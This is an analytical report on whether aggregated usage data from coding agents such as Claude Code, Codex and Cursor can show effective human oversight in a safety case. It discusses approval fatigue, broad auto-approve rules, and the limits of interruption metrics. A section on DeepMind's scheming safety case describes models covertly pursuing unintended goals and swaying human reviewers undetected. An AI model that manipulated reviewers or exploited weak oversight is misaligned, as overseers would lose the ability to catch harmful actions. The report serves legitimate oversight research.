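# Privacy-preserving usage data as evidence of human oversight of AI agents

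## Agents, usage data and human supervision

Companies that offer AI agents keep records, called usage data or telemetry, of how people use them. Some publish figures from these records, such as how often users approve an action, how often they interrupt the agent, and how long they let it work alone. Usage data are "privacy-preserving" when the company releases them only as totals for groups of users, so that nobody has to read the conversations behind the numbers.

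A developer who wants to show that an agent is safe enough to deploy may write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Part of that argument may be that people watch the agent and catch what it does wrong. Usage data seem like natural evidence for this claim, but how strong that evidence is depends on how users' clicks are processed into published percentages.

### Agents and permissions

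An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages. A plain chatbot returns text and leaves the person to act on it. An agent's language model writes a structured request that names a tool and what the tool should do. Other software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. Each such action is a tool call. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses tool calls to compare agents that differ in every other respect. One task can take dozens of tool calls. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 45.6 per session among coding agents on the software platform GitHub, mostly for viewing and editing files and running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

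Many tool calls are harmless, but others delete data, install software or publish code, and somebody has to decide whether they go ahead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first left nearly all of these decisions to the user. The original default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes as "purposefully conservative", required approval for every file write and shell command. The on-screen request for approval is called a permission prompt. A user who tires of prompts can turn on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking, either for one kind of command or for everything.

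The default has since changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks each action in place of the user. People who had already set a different default kept it. The older mode, which Anthropic now calls Manual, is still available. The session below begins in Manual because it produces the most evidence of a person at work.

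### One session and its log

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing payment test in an online shop. The agent reads some files and proposes a shell command to install a newer version of a software library. A permission prompt shows the command, and the developer clicks "Yes". After two more prompts, she switches to auto-approve, and the agent edits files and runs tests for ten minutes without asking. When it starts rewriting the database settings, she interrupts, types a correction and lets it continue. That afternoon, she opens the changes in a separate comparison tool, finds a mistake the agent made in another file and fixes it by hand.

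Claude Code can export an event log to a customer's own monitoring system, and Anthropic documents the log's fields. The table shows the session alongside those fields. The entry for the interruption also draws on Anthropic's study of autonomy, which counted interruptions.

| Moment in the session | What the software can log | What stays outside the log |
|---|---|---|
| She approves the install command | "Accept", the fact that a user made a one-time choice, and how long the agent waited for it | Whether she read the command or understood it |
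| She switches to auto-approve | The old mode, the new mode and often what triggered the change | Why she switched |
| The agent works for ten minutes | Each tool call, with "config" as the source of the permission | Whether she was watching |
| She interrupts | The interruption and the message she types next | What harm, if any, would have followed |
| She reviews the changes that afternoon | Nothing, since she uses another program | The review, the mistake and the repair |

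The value "config" appears when an auto-approve setting allows an action, when an administrator's policy allows it, and when the tool never needs permission, and the event does not indicate which of these applied. The waiting time is more informative, but only when it is short. Nobody reads a long command in half a second, but a wait of forty seconds could mean careful reading or a phone call. Another counter tracks how long a person actively uses the program. Its documentation mentions reading responses, but the user's share of that time is based on keyboard activity, so someone who reads without typing may well leave the same trace as someone who has left the room.

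A customer's export also differs from what reaches the provider. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sends all prompts and model outputs over the network to the service that runs the model, and separately sends Anthropic operational metrics that contain no code or file paths. Users can switch the metrics off, and they are off by default for most customers who reach Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The records that Anthropic does receive are detailed enough for it to reconstruct much of the example session, since the company has published rates of auto-approval and interruption for Claude Code.

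Anthropic can see much less of what agents do when other firms build them on its models. Those firms send requests through the API, an interface for programs, and Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. It can examine one tool call and the context sent with it, but it cannot follow the work from start to finish or see whether a person later checks the result in the customer's own system.

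Checking an agent's work after it has run is not unusual. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, such as listing things the agent must never delete, and planned the work jointly with the agent. They rarely watched it run, and mostly described reviewing its work afterwards with comparison tools and tests. One reported reading and approving every line, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The sample is too small and too concentrated in one company to establish how common either habit is, but the interviews do show that a log of clicks and interruptions can miss the part of the work on which a careful developer spends the most effort.

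### Why the public sees only totals

A provider that holds transcripts could in principle have staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) cites both privacy and practical difficulty as reasons why companies had learned so little from their own data. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people for one study. At five minutes a session, reading them all would take one person about seventeen years of full-time work.

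Privacy would remain a problem even if there were enough people to read every conversation. Coding transcripts can contain passwords and unreleased products, and people tell assistants about their debts and illnesses. The appendix to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) lists the harms that a data release must avoid, including linking a named person to a conversation about bankruptcy and exposing a recognisable company's unannounced plans. Anthropic therefore relies on Anthropic Insights, a tool in which a language model reads the conversations and staff see only summaries of groups above a minimum size. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* concedes that errors in the model's answers "are hard to catch" because no one can read the underlying conversations.

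Outsiders cannot check a published figure by recalculating it, because the records are on the provider's servers. Many records are also kept only briefly. The standard retention period for commercial customers of Claude Code is 30 days, and some organisations arrange for Anthropic to keep no records at all. In a pilot in spring 2026, three outside research groups used Claude usage data to study their own questions, but they too received only totals.

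Outsiders can gather usage data themselves from developers who work in public. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from people who had installed a logging tool and published the results. Anyone can check the full transcripts, but they come from a self-selected group of early adopters. The *AgentLogs* dataset has 635,886 sessions and did not require volunteers, because GitHub displays the logs of its cloud agents on public projects. It excludes private projects and anything developers run on their own machines. Cloud agents also work on their own until they submit their changes for review, so these logs provide little evidence about step-by-step approval. Richards and colleagues describe two other sources, but neither fills the gap. One is a dataset from 43 developers that omits prompts and agent output. The other is a Microsoft analysis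 of 13.5 million conversations whose logs the company did not release.

Findings from public sources can differ from the provider's on basic points. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than users interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found that interruptions were more frequent in the Claude Code sessions they collected. The two analyses cover different users and periods, and may use different definitions. Without Anthropic's records, an outsider cannot tell which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

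### Supervision activity and effective oversight

Approving, rejecting and interrupting are supervision activity, which logs can record. Effective oversight means that a person notices a harmful action and stops or reverses it in time. Either can occur without the other. The developer in the example may have approved the install command without reading it, in which case the log shows supervision activity but she exercised no oversight. Her afternoon review left no trace in the agent's log, but it was oversight, at least if she made the repair before the faulty code did any damage.

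Approval clicks are the weakest evidence of oversight. Logs from OpenAI's coding agent Codex also record whether a user or a rule approved a command. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, recommends these logs for compliance work because an organisation can use them to prove that no shell command ran without a matching rule or "an explicit human click". They can't prove that anyone considered the command before clicking, and Anthropic suspects that many users approve reflexively. The programmer Simon Willison, who writes independently about AI tools, calls the problem confirmation fatigue and doubts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will produce safe behaviour.

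An interruption seems to be better evidence of oversight, since a person must be paying some attention to interrupt. But the reasons Anthropic lists for interrupting include supplying missing technical details, losing patience with a slow agent and having already received enough help, none of which involves preventing harm.

A made-up case shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Let an agent take 10,000 actions in a month, ten of them harmful, and let users reject or interrupt 300. The log gives an intervention rate of 3 percent. That rate is the same whether the 300 include all ten harmful actions or none. Effective oversight concerns only the ten. It is a conditional probability:

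P(a person stops or reverses the action in time | the action is harmful)

Estimating the share of harmful actions that users stop requires knowing which actions were harmful, including those that every user let pass, and the log doesn't label them. If the agent did nothing harmful that month, the records can't show whether users would have stopped a harmful action, however active they were.

Anthropic proposes a looser standard, under which people overseeing an agent need not approve every action but must be "in a position to intervene when it matters". This is a sensible guide to product design because it does not reward pointless clicking, but it is too weak as a standard of proof. A developer who is answering email in another window could stop the agent with one key, but is not watching it closely enough to prevent harm.

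A safety case needs the stronger property, stated precisely enough that it could be proved false. The running example is the claim that "people review the consequential actions of this agent and stop the harmful ones." The first half of the claim is about attention to the actions that matter, so a high approval rate on trivial edits does not support it. The second half is about outcomes. Both halves are about people, so when the auto mode classifier blocks an action, it may make the agent safer, but it does not make the claim any truer.

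Seven steps lie between an event in the developer's session and that claim:

1. Recording: the software logs her click, her change of mode and her interruption, but not what she read.
2. Classification: a language model answers questions about the session, such as whether a human was directing the work.
3. Privacy protection: the provider merges the answers into groups and withholds any group that is too small.
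4. Sampling: the provider chooses which products, users and dates to draw from, in practice before any classification, and her session counts only if it falls within that choice.
5. Interpretation: an analyst decides what the totals mean, for instance whether frequent interruptions point to attentive users or to a poor agent.
6. Reporting: the company selects the figures it will publish and the words that go with them.
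7. Verification: someone without a stake in the result checks that the published figures follow from the records.

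## How a safety case uses evidence of supervision

In a safety case, the claim that "people review the consequential actions of this agent and stop the harmful ones" usually supports a broader conclusion, such as that a company can let its developers use the agent on live systems. The more this conclusion relies on people catching mistakes, the more the usage data have to prove.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

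Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Many recent safety cases for AI follow a scheme called claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result or a log, that establishes facts, and the argument is the rule for inferring the claim from those facts. The person writing a safety case splits a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly.

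For the developer with the failing payment test, her employer's safety case might start from the claim that developers can use the agent in Manual mode on the online shop without unacceptable damage. Three narrower claims could support it: the agent rarely proposes dangerous actions, people review the consequential actions and stop the harmful ones, and backups limit the damage from harmful actions that people don't stop. Tests of the agent give evidence about how often it proposes dangerous actions, and a trial restore would show whether the backups work. Usage data are relevant to the second claim, about human review.

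Lee and colleagues call this a constrained claim because it holds only within stated limits, in this case Manual mode. In the example session, the developer switched to auto-approve after three prompts, so the claim no longer covered her.

A safety case needs an argument connecting its evidence to its claim, and this argument is easy to leave out. Suppose logs show that a person answered the permission prompt for 90 percent of the agent's commands. To use this as support for the claim about people, the author has to argue that those who answered had read the command, that they could recognise a dangerous one, and that the remaining 10 percent did not include the commands that mattered. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt such a step a defeater. An obvious defeater here is that people may approve commands reflexively, and the case is incomplete until its author has answered it.

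Human supervision often appears in a safety case as a barrier, one of several safeguards between the system and the harm. In an example from Lee and colleagues, human review is the second barrier if an automated content filter fails. The deductive argument is that the system is safe if the safeguards are independent and each works. But usage data can show only how people behaved in past sessions. Inferring future behaviour from it is induction, which depends on how well those sessions represent future ones. The safeguards also may not be independent, because a developer who knows that a classifier screens every command may read the commands less carefully.

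### How much harm gets past the reviewers

A little arithmetic shows what the claim about people contributes. Let an agent take N actions, of which a share d are dangerous. People review a share r of the dangerous actions and catch a share c of those they review. Then:

Harmful actions that go through = N × d × (1 − r × c)

As an invented example, let N be 1,000,000 and d be 0.00001, so that ten actions are dangerous. If r is 0.9, people review nine of them. If c is 0.8, they catch 7.2 of those nine on average. The remaining 2.8 are one action that nobody reviewed and an average of 1.8 that people reviewed and let pass.

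Whether 2.8 is acceptable depends on a threshold that the safety case has to state, and many safety cases do not state one. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies on safety cases and found that authors often underspecify the criteria for acceptable risk.

Asking people to review more does not necessarily reduce the harm. With r at 1 and c still at 0.8, two dangerous actions would go through. But if extra prompts tired people so much that c fell to 0.7, three would, which is worse than before. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Perplexity and Anthropic named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation.

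Growth in the number of actions can do more damage than reviewer fatigue. Suppose reviewers can handle 900,000 actions a month and the agent's output doubles to two million. If they choose what to review without regard to danger, r falls to 0.45 and 12.8 of the 20 dangerous actions go through, more than four times as many as before the output doubled.

All of this requires r and c to be the rates for *dangerous* actions. A provider can much more easily measure a review rate for actions in general, but like the intervention rate in the earlier example, that average is almost no evidence about ten actions in a million. With an overall review rate of 90 percent and a catch rate of 0.8, between two and ten of the dangerous actions could go through, depending on how many of them were reviewed.

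*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent depends on the task's perceived risk, their trust in the agent, time and fatigue. Attention to risk should raise r for dangerous actions above the average, but only when the danger is visible. The developer in the example interrupted the agent when it began rewriting database settings, which looks alarming. She approved the installation of a software library with one click, although a compromised library could have done just as much damage. Trust and fatigue probably lower r for every kind of action, including dangerous ones.

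The same caution applies to c. Someone who spots 80 percent of ordinary coding mistakes may spot a much smaller share of disguised commands. Logs can help estimate r, but estimating c requires a setting in which the researcher knows which actions were dangerous.

### What different claims would require

Usage data can support several kinds of claim about supervision. The least demanding kind describes one product over one period, such as a claim that users interrupted a certain percentage of sessions in June. It requires accurate logs, a clear definition of an interruption and a sound sample of sessions, but no information about harm.

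A claim about a trend needs all of this at two or more dates, with the same definitions and comparable users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* brings such a claim into the policy debate. It cites Anthropic's data on experienced users as an indication that oversight changes form with experience and does not disappear. In these data, experienced users auto-approve more often but also interrupt more often. This suggests a change in supervision activity, but it does not show whether experienced users catch more of the harmful actions, or whether the pattern arises because the people who keep using an agent differ from those who give up.

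Claims about all deployments are harder to support because the data must cover every important setting, or the author must explain why the missing settings would look similar. Anthropic cannot reliably reconstruct sessions that other firms run through its API, so its usage data do not support a claim about everyone who supervises an agent built on Claude, let alone agents from other companies.

A safety case can support a bound on failures, such as "users miss no more than 1 percent of dangerous actions", only if someone has identified enough dangerous actions independently of the users. Suppose users stopped all ten dangerous actions in the example. At 95 percent confidence, that record is still compatible with a long-run stopping rate of only 74 percent, because 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05. Supporting a rate of 99 percent would require users to stop about 300 dangerous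 actions without missing any. At ten dangerous actions per million, finding 300 would take about 30 million actions. This calculation also assumes that the 300 are independent, and 300 versions of the same bad command would be much weaker evidence.

The hardest claim to support is the causal one, that supervision prevents harm. A low rate of harm is not enough to show this, because the agent may rarely make dangerous mistakes, or other safeguards may block them. Showing it requires comparing similar users doing similar work with and without supervision, ideally with supervision assigned at random. Claude Code's change of default is not a true natural experiment, because users could stay in Manual mode, and those who did are partly the ones who cared most about approving actions themselves.

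This order is only rough, since a bound on failures in one small product may be easier to establish than an accurate description of every deployment, but it shows how much evidence the oversight claim requires. The claim that people "stop the harmful ones" implies a bound on failures, which is zero if the claim is taken literally. If the safety case also credits supervision for a low rate of harm, it makes a causal claim too. Published usage data mostly consist of descriptions and trends.

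### Quality criteria for field data

Lee and colleagues classify logs and audit trails as operational and field data, one of seven families of evidence. They name five criteria for all evidence: independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness. For field data, they put particular weight on recency and on whether the records are authentic and traceable to a specific version of the system.

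Recency and traceability are hard to achieve for agents because the product changes so quickly. An approval rate from July 2026 describes Claude Code when users made most of the decisions by default. A safety case from October that relied on that rate would describe a form of supervision that many new users never had. Each record should therefore include the model version, the software version and the permission mode. Lee and colleagues point out that customers who build on another company's model may not be told when the supplier updates it, and their evidence then describes a system that no longer exists.

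Coverage and representativeness are easy to confuse. Data that include 90 percent of sessions have high coverage but could still mislead if the missing 10 percent come from organisations that don't allow Anthropic to keep records because their work is sensitive. A random sample of 1 percent would have low coverage but could represent the whole quite well. An oversight claim depends most on whether the data represent the sessions in which an agent could do serious damage.

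Provider data are weakest on independence and reproducibility. The company collects and analyses the records itself, and it benefits if the resulting figure is reassuring. Once it has deleted the records, no one can repeat the calculation, including the company.

Few safety cases have addressed these problems so far. Of the studies Lee and colleagues had collected by August 2025, at most 10 percent connected safety claims to monitoring after deployment. Many also failed to state how independent, recent or complete their evidence was.

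### DeepMind's assumption about oversight

A safety case can depend heavily on human oversight even when it seems to be about something else. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months. Barrett and colleagues (2026) report the reviewers' findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

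DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a model would need to be as good at concealment as the most skilled humans and be aware of its own situation. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked the abilities it would need. The concealment requirement assumed that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. If that is true, and if the company watches its AI at least as closely as its staff, a model would have to be exceptionally good at concealment to get past that oversight.

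The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had assumed this oversight without showing that it worked. The safety case listed "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had historically been sufficient. The safety case did not describe who reviews what, who can approve an action, how quickly anyone can intervene or how they would shut the model down.

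They also gave counterexamples to the premise. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In both cases a single bad change passed the ordinary controls, although nobody was hiding anything. The formula for residual harm includes the number of actions but not how much harm each could do, so a safety case that reports "2.8 actions" must also describe what the worst of them could do.

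Barrett and colleagues add several reasons why people may supervise AI less well than they supervise coworkers. AI systems work faster and produce more than people can realistically review, and reviewers may relax as their trust grows. A model can also influence the reviewer. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions without detection between 35 and 56 percent of the time. An estimate of the catch rate c based on honest mistakes would therefore be too high for an agent that argues persuasively for its harmful action.

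DeepMind had already listed some of these weaknesses, including the volume of AI-written code and the economic pressure to supervise less. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini or meant it as exploratory research, and they applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They regard the weaknesses as typical of the field.

As a remedy, they propose operational evidence of how reviewers and monitors perform in realistic adversarial settings. Usage data could supply part of it. Logs of how Google's staff review the model's work would help to establish r for internal use, the setting the case covered, but figures from outside customers would not transfer easily. Ordinary logs are not adversarial, so DeepMind would also need tests in which someone plants harmful actions and counts how many the staff catch. Even these tests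 could not feasibly establish very low failure rates. The case's reviewers note that systems capable of severe harm must typically be shown to have failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the same arithmetic as before, that would take about three billion trials without a failure.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

EU law will require some providers to gather evidence about oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the summary in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the people responsible for oversight should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* adds that they should be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.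 They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

These are all abilities, and Article 14 doesn't require people to catch any particular share of harmful actions. In this respect, it is closer to Anthropic's standard of being "in a position to intervene" than to the oversight claim.

Article 72 covers monitoring once a system is on the market. As worded in activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, it requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a high-risk system's lifetime to evaluate whether the system still complies with requirements that include Article 14. Records of overrides and stops are an obvious source of such data. The businesses that use the system may supply the data, which would help a provider that cannot follow its customers' sessions from start to finish.

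The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 14 of the AI Act. The article will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products under certain EU safety laws. The original dates were August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

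Article 72 applies from August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But Article 72 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define those systems, so the article probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template.

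Many agents will fall outside both articles. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no legal category for agents and that the duties that apply to an agent depend on what it does and whom it affects. The paper lists agents that screen job applicants as high-risk. For coding agents, it lists transparency duties and, in some cases, cybersecurity rules for the products that receive the code, but no high-risk classification. Companies such as Anthropic that publish figures on how people supervise coding agents will therefore mostly continue to do so by choice.

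## What logs record about supervision

Most published figures on how people supervise coding agents are simple ratios, such as the share of permission prompts that users approve. A change in the agent, the product or the mix of users can shift such a ratio even if people supervise exactly as before.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy used several measures on two datasets. The first came from Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. Some of its results cover all interactive sessions, while comparisons by experience level cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. The second was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API.

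Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it wrote the program that runs them. The program's log marks which session each event belongs to and numbers the events in order. On the API, the customer's own program runs the session. At each step, it sends Anthropic a request containing the instructions and the conversation so far, the model returns the next tool call, and the customer's program carries it out. Grouping these requests into sessions by their text would be error-prone, since a customer's program can shorten the history or divide a job among several agents. If the customer's product has its own approval button, a click on it may not appear in any request. For these reasons, the study reports interruptions and working time only for Claude Code. For the API, Claude judged from each tool call and its context whether a human seemed to be involved.

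### Approvals and rejections

The approval rate is the number of permission prompts that users accept, divided by the number they answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put it at 93 percent in March, and an August post from Anthropic put it at 97 percent. The share of prompts that users rejected therefore fell from 7 to 3 percent. This drop could mean that users were reading less carefully, that the agent proposed fewer bad commands, or that many newcomers had joined who seldom reject anything. Neither post gives the dates or the number of prompts behind its figure, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

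The approval rate also depends on which actions trigger a prompt. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts and rejects three. Eighty were for the same harmless test command, so she allows it permanently. The next week she does the same work, answers 20 prompts and rejects the same three commands. Her approval rate falls from 97 to 85 percent, although her judgement hasn't changed. An analyst could correct for this because the log distinguishes permanent from one-time approvals, according to Anthropic's documentation.

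That log also has a separate value for prompts that the user aborts. Since 97 and 3 add up to 100, Anthropic must have counted aborted prompts in one of the two groups or left them out. With so few rejections, that choice could noticeably change the result. Codex logs have the same complication because, as Vaughan describes, they distinguish approved, denied and aborted actions.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts editing, compared with 3 percent of individual commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. This is plausible, but a rejection means something different in each case. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the option for turning a plan down reads "No, keep planning", which a user might choose to add a detail or to ask for a simpler design. Many plans also come from people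 who switched on planning because they wanted to discuss the work first. A high rejection rate for plans is better evidence of engagement than a low one, but it doesn't show how many of the rejected plans were dangerous.

### Permission settings

Approval rates leave out every action a user allowed in advance. Companies can measure these permissions by counting the sessions or users with a given setting.

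In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among those who had reached 750 sessions. Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to growing trust but says the product's design may explain part of it. Manual approval was the default, so anyone who preferred something else had to find the setting and change it. If auto-approve were the default, people with the same preferences might show the opposite trend, with experienced users adding restrictions.

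By August 2026, 25 percent of all interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which switches off nearly all permission checks. This figure doesn't continue the February series, because it covers users of every experience level and counts only the mode a session starts in. It would exclude the session of the developer with the failing payment test, who turned off the prompts partway through.

Narrower settings can have almost the same effect as bypass mode. An allow-rule lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so permission to run Python is in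 practice permission to delete files or send data elsewhere. If these are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. Anthropic also reports growth of roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

The habit extends beyond Anthropic's customers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI who allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One configuration file gave standing permission for a command that starts another Codex agent with its safeguards off.

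A session can therefore count as Manual even though almost nothing in it triggers a prompt. Counting users instead of sessions doesn't show how often each user turns prompts off. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but that includes both people who did so once, months ago, and people who do it daily.

Permissive settings don't always mean more danger. Permission modes determine whether the agent asks before it acts, while sandboxes and other forms of isolation limit what its actions can reach. A developer who bypasses every prompt on an isolated test machine may be taking less risk than one who approves each command on a live server. A safety case would therefore need data on both the permission mode and the isolation for the same session.

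### Interruptions and questions

The interruption rate is the share of turns in which the user stops the agent before it finishes. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops working. In the February study, people with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9 percent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent.

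Longer turns could produce much of this increase by themselves. If users have a 5 percent chance of interrupting in each minute, they will interrupt 5 percent of one-minute turns and nearly 10 percent of two-minute turns, without watching any more closely. Experienced users may well have longer turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the June study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical prompt from someone with expert knowledge of the task set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but the two probably overlap. Anthropic adds that experienced users may also attempt harder work, which requires more human input.

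The interruption rate also depends on the approval mode and the speed of the service. Someone who approves each command can reject a bad one at the prompt and has little reason to interrupt, while a user on auto-approve has to interrupt to stop it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude attributed 32 percent to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. A week of slow servers could therefore raise the interruption rate even if users were no more vigilant than before.

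Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, the opposite of the trend among its experienced customers. Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period, and the company interpreted the fall as people needing to intervene less. Since a rise may indicate attentive users and a fall may indicate a better agent, neither is evidence of good supervision by itself.

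Other companies use "interruption" for different events. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and its Auto-review feature uses a classifier to check actions that no sandbox or standing permission already covers. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak count an interruption when the agent stops to ask the user. OpenAI's Codex has a feature of the same name, and Trębacz and colleagues also count the agent's stops for human input. Baumann and colleagues, who collected their sessions from volunteers, count users stopping the agent, as Anthropic does.

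| Product | Event | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | User stops the agent | Turn | 5 percent for new users, about 9 percent for experienced ones |
| Eight coding agents, volunteers' logs | User stops the agent | Turn | 4.5 percent |
| Cursor with Auto-review | Agent stops to ask the user | Chat, if it happens at least once | About 7 percent |
| Codex with Auto-review, inside OpenAI | Agent stops to ask the user | Action | About 3 in 10,000 |

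The Cursor figure mostly describes a classifier, which blocks around 4 percent of the actions it reviews. When it blocks one, the agent can often find another approach without involving the user. Gomes and McPeak compare the 7 percent with customers who had previously seen roughly 40 percent of actions blocked, but the 7 percent is a share of chats and the 40 percent is a share of actions, so the difference doesn't measure an improvement. Cursor's sandbox also reduces interruptions. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026), sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than agents without a sandbox. Fewer stops mean less work for the user, but they don't indicate how carefully the user handles the remaining ones.

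Users can interrupt an agent, but the agent can also stop to ask them a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic describes stops like these as "an important kind of oversight in deployed systems". They give people a chance to intervene, but the agent chooses when to stop and may not recognise which actions need a second opinion. Of the reasons Claude gave for stopping, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11 percent were to seek approval or confirmation before an action.

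The company can also change how often the agent asks questions, through training or product features, without any change in its users. Auto mode, for instance, nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation. A fall in questions after August 2026 may therefore result directly from the new default.

### Objections after the agent has acted

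Users who let a turn finish can still object in their next message. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to classify these messages as corrections, rejections, failure reports or no objection. Users pushed back in 45.7 percent of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted, so an interruption rate alone would leave out most objections. These objections generally come after the agent has acted, when a bug can still be fixed but a sent email can't be recalled.

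Baumann and colleagues also found that only 59.4 percent of the code that agents produced survived into a commit, the step in which a developer saves a set of changes to the project's history. Developers left out nearly 30 percent of the agents' code, and most of the other code that didn't survive was lost when agents rewrote their own work. Of all the measures, this survival rate comes closest to a record of review after the fact.

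In sessions where the agent wrote almost all of the committed code, 65 percent of its output survived. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's code may have been closer to what the developers wanted in these sessions, or the developers may have been less critical. Deleted code also includes abandoned experiments that were never dangerous.

Cursor reports that more than 30 percent of the pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) merged at its own company come from agents working autonomously in cloud sandboxes. This figure does not measure how closely a person examined each change before merging it.

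### Working time and parallel agents

Turn duration is the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn duration in Claude Code was about 45 seconds and changed little. Anthropic focused on the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

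Longer turns can result from harder tasks or from users who trust the agent more. Using a faster model or dividing the work among parallel agents shortens them. Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain the increase in turn length, because turns lengthened smoothly, without a jump when a new model came out. The mix of users also affects turn length. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of Claude Code users doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the newcomers may have changed the distribution.

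Data from outside the company show a similar extreme. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, the 99.9th percentile was almost an hour. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which used telemetry from companies running Claude Code, put the top 0.1 percent at more than an hour. Neither source can show whether anyone was watching during that time.

OpenAI has published more about running time than about supervision. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) adds up the time that all of a user's Codex agents were active in a day. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of agent work. At the 99th percentile, the total was recently about 71 hours in an average day, or three agents working around the clock. These totals include pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses, so if a user takes 20 minutes to answer an agent's prompt,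 the wait may count as running time.

Johnston and colleagues also counted how many agents each person ran at once. In the week before June 11, about two thirds of outside users never had two agents working in parallel for more than 30 seconds. Nearly 29 percent of OpenAI's staff ran five or more at some point. These figures are most useful for showing the limits of live supervision. Nobody can closely watch 71 hours of agent work in a day, so a safety case for such users would have to rely on later review or automated checks. A low count isn't evidence of close supervision, because someone running a single agent may not be watching it.

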